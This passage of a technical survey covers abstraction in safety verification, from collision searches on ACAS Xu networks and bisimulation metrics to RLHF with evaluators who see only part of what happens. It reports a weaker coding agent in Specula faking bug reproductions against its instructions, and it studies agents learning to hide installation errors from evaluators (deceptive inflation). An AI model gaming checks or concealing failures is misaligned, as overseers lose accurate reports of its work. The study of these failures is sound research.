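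The search ran backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 68 mph and 1.5 degrees, and divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept only the cells in which the network would have given the command that led there. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. If the search reached that distance, it had found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

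Bak and Tran then replayed the path with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart, the program halved one of the three grid steps, taking each in turn, and searched again. Halving a grid step splits cells everywhere, whereas CEGAR would have split only the cell where the replay broke. However, Bak and Tran point out that a search for collisions can begin with the regions that looked unsafe on the previous grid. They prove that this process eventually either finds a real collision or proves that the rounded system is safe.

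The first grid produced unsafe paths in less than a minute, and the original networks failed on them too, before any refinement. Bak and Tran describe four collisions in detail:

| Speed of own aircraft | Speed of intruder | Time from start to collision | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 mph | 759 mph | 58 seconds | turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but too slowly to escape |
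| 78 mph | 750 mph | 61 seconds | turned back into the path of an intruder approaching from behind |
| 657 mph | 817 mph | 75 seconds | kept turning right in the last seconds |
| 76 mph | 266 mph | 159 seconds | switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one shortly before the collision |

The collision at 78 mph is the most worrying, because the aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path and would have been safe without the system. Engineers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them in a large set of simulated encounters. Because this comparison measures average performance, a system can do well on it and still cause accidents that would not otherwise have happened.

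The collision at 657 mph only just counts as one, since the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other and the limit is 500. It was also harder to find, because the grid had to become finer before a suspicious path turned out to be real. In the collision at 76 mph, the command switched just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, and Bak and Tran think the jump between them probably caused the error. The network received very different numbers for almost identical situations, so the fault lay in an unnecessary distinction rather than a merge.

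Random simulation would have had trouble finding some of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations of that kind, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 234 mph, while the backward search found the collision at 657 mph.

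They also obtained a proof for part of the range. When the own aircraft flew at 682 to 818 mph and the grid steps for position and speed were halved, the rounded system had no collisions. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each command exactly and immediately. These assumptions strengthen the collision findings, because the system fails even in ideal conditions, but they weaken the proof, because real intruders turn and real sensors err. The program also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 818 mph each close a gap of 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass within 500 feet between two checks. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the original table, so their results do not show how many of the collisions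 the compression introduced.

A company could make the proof apply directly by building the rounding into the aircraft's software. The controller would then treat every state in a cell the same way, so the representative reading would describe it accurately. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, though it would make the controller's decisions slightly worse.

An earlier study of a simpler system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, allowed for every command that a network could give within a cell and took 227 processor-hours. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method took about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours, even though its networks were larger. Their method proves less but finds real collisions easily, while the earlier method's false alarms make it poor at finding them. The earlier method can also allow for inexact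 sensors and delays by the pilot.

### Later work on neural networks

Other researchers apply the CEGAR loop to the network itself. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the verifier replaces a network with a smaller one that allows every behaviour of the original, and possibly more, so if the smaller network is safe, the original is too. If the verifier finds a counterexample that does not work on the original, it makes the smaller network more precise and tries again. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a method for networks that avoid collisions by climbing or descending. It either verified them or listed all their counterexamples, in 47 to 300 seconds.

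A different repair leaves the network's errors in place and stores corrections for them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this on two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared each network with the original table at every grid point and recorded the points where the two disagreed. In flight, the software uses the network only if it finds no recorded correction. The best networks matched the table at 97% or more of the points, and the combined system matched it at all of them. For turns, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table.

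The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Earlier work on the same idea divided the inputs into boxes and used a verification tool to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Where the tool could not confirm this, the system stored the table's answer for that box. This assumes the worst about each unconfirmed box, which uses extra memory rather than causing false alarms. The newer method covers a finer grid and more situations, but it does not check the network between the points. In both versions, "correct" means matching the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the corrected network will give the same advice.

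### AI agents as the system and as the engineer

An AI agent that uses tools is much harder to verify than a network with seven inputs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software task can take over 100 and a research task over 500. One tool checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes, but only if the graph is fixed in advance. An agent that writes text chooses from around 100,000 possible tokens at each step, so a model checker cannot explore every continuation.

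Dantas and colleagues list CEGAR for agent plans as an open research direction. A verifier could merge low-risk actions, such as queries that only read data, concentrate on high-risk ones, and split the merged actions when a false alarm shows the need. As with the valve light, the danger determines which merges are safe. Reading a public page and reading a password file can share a cell if the danger is that an agent deletes files, but not if the danger is that it leaks secrets, because merging them would then violate the theorem's condition.

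Agents can also do the engineer's part. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI coding agents read a program, decide which properties it should have, write an abstract model of it and run a model checker. The properties determine what the model leaves out. For a hash map, a data structure that stores entries under keys, the agents modelled each slot in detail because one property was that no entry gets lost. They left out the function that assigns keys to slots because no property depended on it.

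When the model checker finds a violation, Specula's agents try to reproduce it in the real code. If they fail, they look for the mistake in the model or the property, correct it and check again. This resembles the CEGAR loop, except that the corrections can change any part of the model, not just the cells. In 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. One was a deadlock that had been in a widely used library of the GCC compiler for at least five years. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. A typical system took under four hours and cost $57.

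About 48% of the violations that reached the reproduction stage were real bugs, and about 49% were false alarms that the agents used to correct their models or properties. Reproduction is therefore essential, but its reliability depends on the agent that performs it. With a weaker language model, 39 false bugs reached this stage. In six of those cases, the agent made the reproduction appear to succeed by putting the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. Cheng and colleagues saw no such cheating with the stronger model they normally used.

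To keep the search manageable, Specula checks reduced models that each cover one scenario and contain only part of the main model's behaviour. A violation in a reduced model is in principle also a violation in the main model, so these models are useful for finding bugs. They are unsuitable for proving that there are none, because a bug may lie in behaviour they leave out. Existential abstraction adds behaviour instead, so a pass can be trusted but an alarm needs checking.

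### Dangers outside the property and the model

Even a complete proof covers only the property someone wrote down. The traffic-light property requires the light to return to red, so a junction where all directions turn green together can satisfy it. CEGAR will not reveal the problem, because it splits cells only to settle the stated property. A distinction that matters only for some other danger can stay merged even after the model checker has correctly verified that property.

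Errors in a property are easier to notice when the property is too strict. For a network switch, Specula's agents assumed that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. The model checker found four legitimate situations in which both are, and the agents corrected the property after each one. A property that is too loose raises no alarm, so nothing prompts anyone to correct it. The agents also take most of their properties at least partly from the program's code and comments, so they may accept a developer's mistake as the intended behaviour. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their properties may be incomplete and so miss bugs.

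Translating a requirement into formal language can also introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues report that language models translating descriptions into a standard planning language produced valid syntax more than 96% of the time, but on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. A model checker can still prove a mistranslated property, so a successful proof doesn't show that the translation is correct.

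The proof also depends on the "concrete" model, which is itself an abstraction of the world. In Bak and Tran's model, intruders never turn, and a model of the Three Mile Island valve in which the valve always moved as signalled would have had no stuck-open state. Replaying a counterexample in such a model cannot expose the omission. Specula's agents therefore also record runs of the real program and check that the model allows them. This can reveal missing behaviour only if it occurs in a recorded run.

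Reinforcement learning often has only a reward and no written property, so researchers have looked for ways to group states by how similar their future rewards and transitions are.

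## Reinforcement learning: grouping states by how similarly they behave

Two states count as similar, and can share a cell, if they lead to the same rewards, now and later, whatever the agent does. This test lets a designer build an abstraction without writing down any property, but it can separate two states only if they lead to different rewards.

### Bisimulation

The exact version of this idea is *bisimulation*, a notion from the theory of concurrent programs. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004, give the definition for MDPs. Bisimulation sorts the states into the largest possible cells such that any two states *s* and *t* in the same cell meet two conditions for every action:

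- *s* and *t* give the same immediate reward.
- *s* and *t* pass the test for lumpability, meaning that they have the same chance of moving to each cell.

The definition looks circular because it refers to the cells it defines. An algorithm avoids this by starting with all states in one cell. It separates states with different rewards, then separates states with different chances of reaching the new cells, and repeats the second step until no cell splits.

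Bisimulation is too strict because it requires exact equality. Ferns and colleagues show this with four states, *s*, *t*, *u* and *v*, and a single action. The system sometimes moves to *v* from *s* and *t*, but never from *u*. If all four rewards are zero, all four states share a cell. If *v* gives a reward of one millionth, *v* gets its own cell, and *s* and *t* stay together only if their chances of moving to *v* are identical. If one chance is 0.5 and the other is 0.500001, *s* and *t* go in different cells, although the difference hardly affects the reward an agent can get. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities from data, and two estimates almost never agree exactly, so bisimulation would merge very few states in practice.

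### A distance instead of a yes or no

Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a *bisimulation metric*, a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and small for nearly bisimilar ones. The version in their follow-up paper, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), becomes the following when it uses the MDP's own discount factor γ:

d(*s*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of [ |R(*s*, *a*) − R(*t*, *a*)| + γ · W(P(*s*, *a*), P(*t*, *a*)) ]

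Here R(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and P(*s*, *a*) is the probability distribution of the next state. Because of the maximum, one action with different results in two states is enough to separate them.

W is the *transport distance* between the two distributions. Ferns and colleagues explain it with a pile of sand shaped like P(*s*, *a*) and a hole of the same volume shaped like P(*t*, *a*). Moving one unit of sand from state *x* to state *y* takes d(*x*, *y*) units of work, and W is the least work needed to fill the hole. If *s* and *t* lead to different but similar states, the sand travels only a short way and W is small. A simpler measure, *total variation*, measures how much of the two distributions does not overlap and ignores how far apart the states are. In a test on a small grid with a high discount factor, total variation jumped from merging no states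 to merging all of them, though it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

The distance d appears on both sides of the equation because W uses it to measure how far probability must be moved between states. A program can solve the equation by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round gives the largest difference in immediate reward, and each further round takes one more future step into account. If γ is below 1, there is exactly one solution. This solution changes smoothly with the rewards and probabilities, so small errors in their estimates cause only small errors in the distances.

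### What a small distance guarantees

Ferns and colleagues prove that

|V\*(*s*) − V\*(*t*)| ≤ d(*s*, *t*)

where V\*(*s*) is the *optimal value* of *s*, the expected total of discounted rewards under the best policy. If no two states in a cell are more than 0.1 apart, the best totals an agent can expect from them differ by at most 0.1. The reverse does not hold, since two states can have the same optimal value and still be far apart.

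A planner that works only with the cells makes larger errors, because it confuses states again at every step. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) bounds these errors for models that use the average reading. With states at most 0.1 apart and γ = 0.9, the optimal values in the reduced model can be wrong by up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this is a tenth of the largest possible total, which is 10. Computing the distances can also take longer than solving the original MDP.

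All of these guarantees concern total reward. They don't rule out a cell that contains both safe and unsafe states, as two small examples show.

### A hazard that the reward leaves out

Suppose two states of a factory machine differ only in whether its safety guard is in place. The reward counts finished parts, the guard has no effect on production, and no action moves the guard. Each state therefore leads back to itself and gives the same reward as the other. The equation becomes

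d = 0 + 0.9 × d

which has the single solution d = 0. The two states are exactly bisimilar, so they merge at any threshold.

The bound still holds because the best totals from the two states are equal, but the guard is in place in only one of them. Nobody has written a property about the guard, as a model checker would require, and the reward does not include it either.

Now suppose each step without the guard reduces the reward by 0.1. Then d = 0.1 + 0.9 × d, so d = 1, and a threshold of 0.1 keeps the states apart. The distance is ten times the penalty per step, so a penalty of 0.005 would give a distance of 0.05 and the states would merge again. Including the hazard in the reward therefore keeps the states apart only if the penalty is large enough for the chosen threshold.

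### A certain disaster below the threshold

In the second example, the reward does account for the disaster. A safe state always leads back to itself and has reward 0. Its neighbour also has reward 0, but at each step the system has a 0.001 probability of moving from it to a permanent disaster state, where the reward is -1 per step. Actions have no effect in any state.

The distance between the safe state and the disaster, D, satisfies D = 1 + 0.9 × D, so D = 10. The distance between the safe state and its neighbour is

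d = 0 + 0.9 × (0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × d)

which gives d = 0.009/0.1009, or about 0.089. A threshold of 0.1 merges the two states. Yet from the neighbour the system falls within 1,000 steps with a probability of 63%, within 5,000 steps with a probability of more than 99%, and eventually with certainty.

The calculation contains no error. The optimal value of the safe state is 0 and that of its neighbour is about −0.089, so the distance matches the difference exactly. The distance is small because of discounting, since the disaster is typically about a thousand steps away. A higher discount factor changes the result considerably:

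| Discount factor | Distance from safe state to neighbour | Distance from safe state to disaster | First distance as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.089 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 easily separates the two states on this scale. In their first paper, Ferns and colleagues suggest multiplying reward differences by 1 − γ, which keeps all distances between 0 and 1. The distance between the two states is then about 0.09, so the same threshold merges them. A threshold therefore means little unless the discount factor and the scale are also given.

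Averaging the merged states hides the danger further. If the neighbour has a weight of 1% in its cell, the reduced model gives the whole cell a 0.00001 probability of falling at each step, and the expected time to disaster rises from 1,000 steps to 100,000. This estimate is far too optimistic for the neighbour and wrongly assigns risk to the safe states in the cell.

### Distances without discounting

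Setting γ to 1 would give a distant disaster its full weight, but the equation would no longer determine the distances. For the distance d between the machine with its guard and the machine without it, the equation would become d = 0 + d, which is true for every number.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) solves this problem by defining the distance through a game. The first player chooses one of the two states and an action in it, trying to expose a difference in reward. The second player chooses a matching action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The first player scores the difference between the two rewards, and the game continues from the new pair. The distance is the expected total score when both play as well as they can. If later scores are discounted and the second player must copy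 the first player's action, this distance is the metric of Ferns and colleagues.

By these definitions, an undiscounted metric separates the two states in the second example. The game starts with the safe state and its neighbour, and the neighbour's side eventually falls into the disaster. The first player then scores 1 at every step forever, so the distance is infinite and exceeds any threshold. The undiscounted metric does not help with the missing guard, because the first player never scores there and the distance is still 0.

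An infinite distance is also a poor measure of how bad the danger is. The distance would be infinite even if the chance of falling were one in a trillion per step, or if the "disaster" were a permanent loss of 0.0001 a step. The bounds that Zurek and colleagues prove do not cover this example either. They require the optimal total reward to be finite from every state, or the best long-run average to be the same from every state. From the neighbour, the total is minus infinity and the long-run average is −1 instead of 0.

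The undiscounted metric is more informative when the harm is limited. If the disaster carries a one-time penalty of 1, the distance is exactly 1, however small the chance of falling at each step, and the bound applies. With γ = 0.9, the distance would be only about 0.009.

Much of the paper concerns conditions that keep distances finite. In general, the second player must be able to bring the two sides into the same state, after which they can move together and the score stops rising. This can fail even in systems where every state can be reached from every other. On a ring where an agent can only stay put or move anticlockwise, the first player can keep the two sides from ever meeting by repeatedly switching sides. Zurek and colleagues therefore also define a *directed* metric, in which the first player always controls the same side. It is finite under certain conditions, including that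 the system can always stay where it is for a step and that all states it can keep returning to are reachable from one another. A system with both a permanent disaster state and a permanently safe state violates the last condition. The resulting infinite distances are useful for safety because they mark irreversible harm, though they may be a nuisance in planning.

### Distances between a model and the real system

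The same approach can compare states in two different MDPs, such as a simulator and the machine it imitates. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) points out that most work uses the metrics only to merge states within one MDP. The metrics could also help an engineer choose the small model closest to a large system.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves that the distance between a state in one MDP and a state in another limits the difference between their optimal values. This distance also obeys a version of the triangle inequality, so errors from several approximations add up in a predictable way. Under the representative reading, if no state is further than σ from its representative, the values are wrong by at most σ/(1 − γ), half of what an earlier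 bound allowed.

They also limit the loss from training a policy in one MDP and using it in another. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20 times the largest distance between matched states, plus 19 times the policy's loss in the first MDP. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, this bound always held, while an earlier measure of similarity often failed to limit the loss.

The second example shows that such a bound can look tolerable even when the real system is certain to end in disaster. If a simulator leaves out the fall, the neighbour is permanently safe in the simulator but not in reality. The simulated neighbour then behaves like the safe state, and its distance from the real neighbour is again 0.089. For a policy that is optimal in the simulator, the bound on the loss is about 1.8, against a possible total cost of 10.

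Computing these distances also requires knowing how the real system behaves. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are enough. For three states, rewards that differ by at most 1, and γ = 0.9, it requires about 13 million samples of each action in each state to estimate the distances to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, but an error of 0.1 is already larger than the distance of 0.089. Tao and colleagues name discounting as the main limitation of their work, because most of their bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1.

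### Learned distances and how they fail

A robot that works from camera images has too many states to list, so programs learn an *encoder*, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers. *Deep Bisimulation for Control*, a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains the encoder so that the distance between two encodings matches the right-hand side of the metric's equation, which is the difference in reward plus the discounted transport distance between the predicted next encodings. A second network, trained at the same time, makes the predictions. If a video plays in the background and has no effect on the rewards, the encoder learns to ignore it.

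These methods usually drop the maximum over actions, which is hard to compute when there are many actions. They use an *on-policy* metric, which compares only the average rewards and transitions under the agent's current policy. This merges more states. If a button is harmless in one room and deadly in another, and the current policy never presses it, the two rooms can have distance zero. Kemertas and Jepson prove that small changes in policy cause only small changes in the metric, but their bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards from 0 to 1, it allows a distance to change by up to 2, out of a maximum of 10, when 1% of the probability shifts from some actions to others.

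In one test, 200 states formed 20 groups of equivalent states, and the agent updated its metric, its cells and its policy in turn. When it switched completely to the new policy each time, its cells kept changing and it never found the 20 groups. It found them when it changed its policy more gradually.

Averaging over actions can also hide differences in reward. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. In one state, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. In another state, the rewards are swapped. The average reward is 0.5 in both states. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes how the metric compares rewards by using distances between state-action pairs. The revised metric can separate some states that the usual on-policy metric merges.

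Sparse rewards cause a more serious failure. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that no on-policy distance can exceed the largest difference in reward under the current policy, divided by 1 − γ. Until the agent finds a reward, all these differences are zero, and so are the distances. The encoder can then map every state to the same point, merging them all into a single cell. Rare rewards are nearly as bad because they keep the average distance small. For deterministic systems, the paper shows that the average distance between two visited states equals the average difference in their rewards, divided by 1 − γ. If one visited state in a thousand gives a reward of 1 and the rest give none, the average distance at γ = 0.9 is about 0.02.

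Accidents are also sparse rewards. In the second example, about nine in ten 100-step runs starting from the neighbour end without a fall. An encoder trained only on those runs has no evidence that the neighbour differs from the safe state, so it can place the two at distance 0 instead of 0.089. The problem is worst for dangers that have not yet caused an accident.

The opposite failure is *explosion*. If the prediction network produces encodings outside the normal range, the next round of training increases the distances to match, so they can grow without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by capping the size of the encodings. To prevent collapse, they reward the agent for reaching states it could not predict and train the encoder to retain enough information to tell which action led from one state to the next.

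They tested these changes on a simulated cart that balances a pole, after shrinking the range of angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual size. The original method performed poorly, and adding the cap alone improved it greatly. When they added irrelevant random inputs, a standard algorithm without the metric also failed, while the cap combined with the extra rewards still worked. On a task in which a car must climb a hill, every method without the extra rewards kept scoring near zero. The improved method also clearly outperformed the original on two simulated robots controlled from images.

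These tests measured how well the agents performed their tasks, not whether their encoders retained hazards. The changes help with some hazards more than others. With information about actions, the encoder retains what the agent can influence, such as the position of its own arm, but Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong note that it can still ignore everything else. They count this as an advantage because it filters out distractions, but a gas leak or an approaching vehicle may also be beyond the agent's influence. Rewarding an agent for reaching unpredictable states is also risky outside a simulator, since an accident may be one of them. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information that seems irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

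### Good on average, unknown in rare states

Some learned abstractions come with guarantees. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with an agent that has already learned a policy, and use records of its behaviour to train a small finite-state model that a model checker can examine. They measure how often this model mispredicts the next abstract state and use that error to bound the bisimulation distance between real states and their abstract versions.

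The limit applies to the average over the states the agent visits. With an error of 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the average distance is at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two particular states in the same cell, Delgrange and colleagues get the limit by multiplying this figure by the sum of the reciprocals of the states' visit frequencies. If the agent spends 10% of its time in each state, the limit is 0.009 × (10 + 10) = 0.18. If it spends 10% in one and 0.01% in the other, the limit is about 90. No distance on this scale can exceed 1, so the guarantee provides no evidence that those two states are similar, though they might be.

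More data solves this only if it includes the rare states. By their formula, about 22,000 steps are enough to estimate the average error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. An event that happens once in a million steps has about a 2% chance of occurring in that time, so a team could confirm that its abstraction is good on average without ever recording the accident it is worried about.

The guarantees also assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning roughly that the agent keeps returning to every part of it. Delgrange and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because training usually happens in episodes that each end with a reset. The agent then leaves even a disaster state when the next episode starts. In the second example, without resets, the system eventually spends all its time in the disaster. The neighbour's long-run frequency is zero, so an average over long-run behaviour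 gives no weight to the state in which a warning would still have been useful.

### Adding labels and costs

The most direct repair is to specify which differences matter for safety when building the abstraction. Delgrange and colleagues attach labels to states, such as "failure", and require that merged states have the same labels. They copy each label directly into a bit reserved for it in the abstract state. A "guard missing" label would keep the two states of the factory machine apart even if the reward did not depend on the guard and the agent almost never worked without it. Unlike the limits on average distance, this protection does not weaken for rare states.

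In the second example, a "disaster" label does not distinguish the safe state from its neighbour, because neither is a disaster yet. Delgrange and colleagues also use a distance based on labels, which is 1 if two states' labels differ and otherwise the discounted transport distance between their next states. For the safe state and its neighbour, this distance is about 0.009 at γ = 0.9. Their guarantees concern the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, which is also about 0.9% from the neighbour, although the undiscounted probability is 100%.

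A label such as "can still reach the disaster" would separate the two states. A program can compute it by searching backwards from the disaster, using only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Existential abstraction also ignores probabilities, so CEGAR would split the two states after a false alarm. But in many real systems some disaster is possible from almost every state, so the label would separate few of them. A more useful label might be "more than a 1% chance of disaster within 10,000 steps". It has no discount factor to shrink the danger, but it requires good estimates of rare events.

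Engineers can also include a separate safety cost in the metric by adding *w* times the difference in cost to the difference in reward. The distance then limits the difference in optimal value for any agent that subtracts up to *w* times the cost from its reward. In the second example, counting the disaster at ten times its cost raises the distance from 0.089 to 0.89, above the threshold of 0.1. Unlike a label, though, a cost makes a merge less likely without forbidding it. If the chance of falling is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the distance drops to about 0.009 and the states merge again.

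*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) makes a similar change for a different purpose. It adds people's group membership to the states that the metric compares. In that case the designers know in advance which attribute matters.

The main objection to labels and costs is that someone must first name the hazard. An engineer can add a "guard missing" label only after thinking of the guard and finding a way to detect it. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the labels of all states are known. They also note that several methods for keeping an agent safe while it learns need an abstract model of the environment's safety aspects. Those methods therefore also depend on someone naming the hazards first. Labeling everything that might matter is impractical, because each yes-or-no label can double the number of cells.

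This objection is right about unknown hazards, but many accidents involve known ones, such as jaywalkers in Tempe and the sticking valve at Three Mile Island. For known hazards, a label is an easy way to prevent a merge that the reward would allow. For hazards that nobody has named, an encoder can be trained to reconstruct the whole image instead of keeping only what predicts reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that this stores unnecessary detail, but some of that detail could turn out to matter. The encoder can still lose a small warning light, because the light takes up so few pixels that omitting it hardly changes the reconstruction error.

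All of these distances take the reward as given. A reward learned from people's judgements can omit a hazard because the people who judged the agent's behaviour could not see it.

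## Reward learning when the evaluator sees only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system's behaviour usually see only a partial record of it, such as a video, a log or a final answer. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand was holding it. Grasping the ball and appearing to grasp it looked the same on video, so the training rewarded both.

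The robot learned through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which evaluators repeatedly pick the better of two outputs. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the AI system to get high scores from the reward model. The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to write the reward by hand. Companies have used RLHF or variants of it for ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

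### A model of the evaluator

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from an evaluator with a partial view. Let a *history* *h* be the full sequence of states in one run, and let G(*h*) be its *return*, the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only an observation O(*h*), which other histories may share. From an observation *o* they form a belief B(*h′* | *o*), the probability that history *h′* produced it. They then judge the run by the average return of the histories they consider possible:

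G_obs(*h*) = sum over all histories *h′* of B(*h′* | O(*h*)) × G(*h′*)

This is the *observation return function*. It is the average reading of a cell, with the evaluator's beliefs as the weights.

The evaluator usually prefers the observation with the higher average. If the averages differ by *d*, they choose that observation with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β measures how reliable their choices are. With β = 1 and *d* = 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

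Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats these choices as comparisons of true returns. But the evaluator compared values of G_obs, so with enough comparisons RLHF can recover the differences in G_obs exactly. The AI system therefore learns to maximize how good its behaviour looks, and more data of the same kind and better optimization only bring it closer to that goal. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the evaluator optimistic, since real people are less consistent, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

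### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a few characters to a command that make the computer discard any error messages.

In a simplified example with invented values, a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error 0, and a failure with a hidden error −1, because the user doesn't know that something needs fixing. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so an empty log can mean either success or a hidden failure.

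If the evaluator believes that a silent log means success with probability *p*, they value it at 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1. They value a visible failure at 0, so they rate the agent higher for hiding errors than for showing them once *p* exceeds 1/6. Even an evaluator who thinks four out of five silent logs come from hidden failures rewards the agent for hiding errors.

Now suppose that half of all installations succeed and that *p* is 0.5, which makes silence worth 2:

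| Policy | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2 | 2 |

RLHF picks the worse policy, even though the evaluator isn't gullible. The evaluator believes that half of silent logs are successes, which is true of an agent that hides every error. The mistake is applying the same belief to an agent that shows its errors, whose silent logs are all successes and should be rated 5. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced each run, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

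### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways the learned policy can go wrong, both by comparison with a reference policy, here the policy with the highest true return. A run's *overestimation error* is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. Its *underestimation error* is likewise how much worse it looks than it is.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it looks better to the evaluator. In the example, the evaluator never overestimates the policy that shows errors. With the policy that hides them, half of the runs are worth −1 but look like 2, so the average overestimation is 1.5. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

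A policy shows *overjustification* if it has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference policy. The agent gives up too much true return to correct the evaluator's false impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

A very suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification in the installation example. If *p* is 0.1, the evaluator values silence at −0.4, so the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. But quiet successes now look bad too. Suppose the agent can print a long log that proves its success, but reading it is so tedious that the success is then worth only 3. The agent will print the log because doing so raises its apparent average from −0.2 to 1.5, even though its true average falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

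The paper's central theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best. This follows because how good a policy looks equals its true return, plus its average overestimation, minus its average underestimation. If the learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, its overestimation must be higher than the best policy's, its underestimation lower, or both. Higher overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

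The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator chooses according to the model, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons. It doesn't predict how often RLHF goes wrong. A partial view does no harm if the best policy also looks best to the evaluator.

Choosing the right amount of suspicion does not always help, as the paper's own version of the example shows. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit for graphics chips. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −5 − *r*, where *r* is the penalty for hiding. Success always leaves a message here, so if there is no message, either the agent hid a failure or it never tried to install CUDA. Hiding a failure looks better to the evaluator than showing it if, seeing no message, the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden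 failure below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% for *r* = 1.

If CUDA installations succeed less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. With a trusting evaluator, it tries to install CUDA anyway and hides any failures, while with a suspicious evaluator it tries but leaves errors visible, because stopping would leave no CUDA output in the log, which would look like a cover-up. At a success rate of 10%, stopping gives a reward of 1, while trying with visible errors gives an average reward of −2.5. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF can't find the best policy in this situation, however suspicious the evaluator is.

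### What the feedback cannot tell apart

If developers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could account for them when interpreting the feedback. Even then, different return functions can lead to the same feedback, so no amount of data can identify the true one. Lang and colleagues call the set of differences between these return functions the *ambiguity*.

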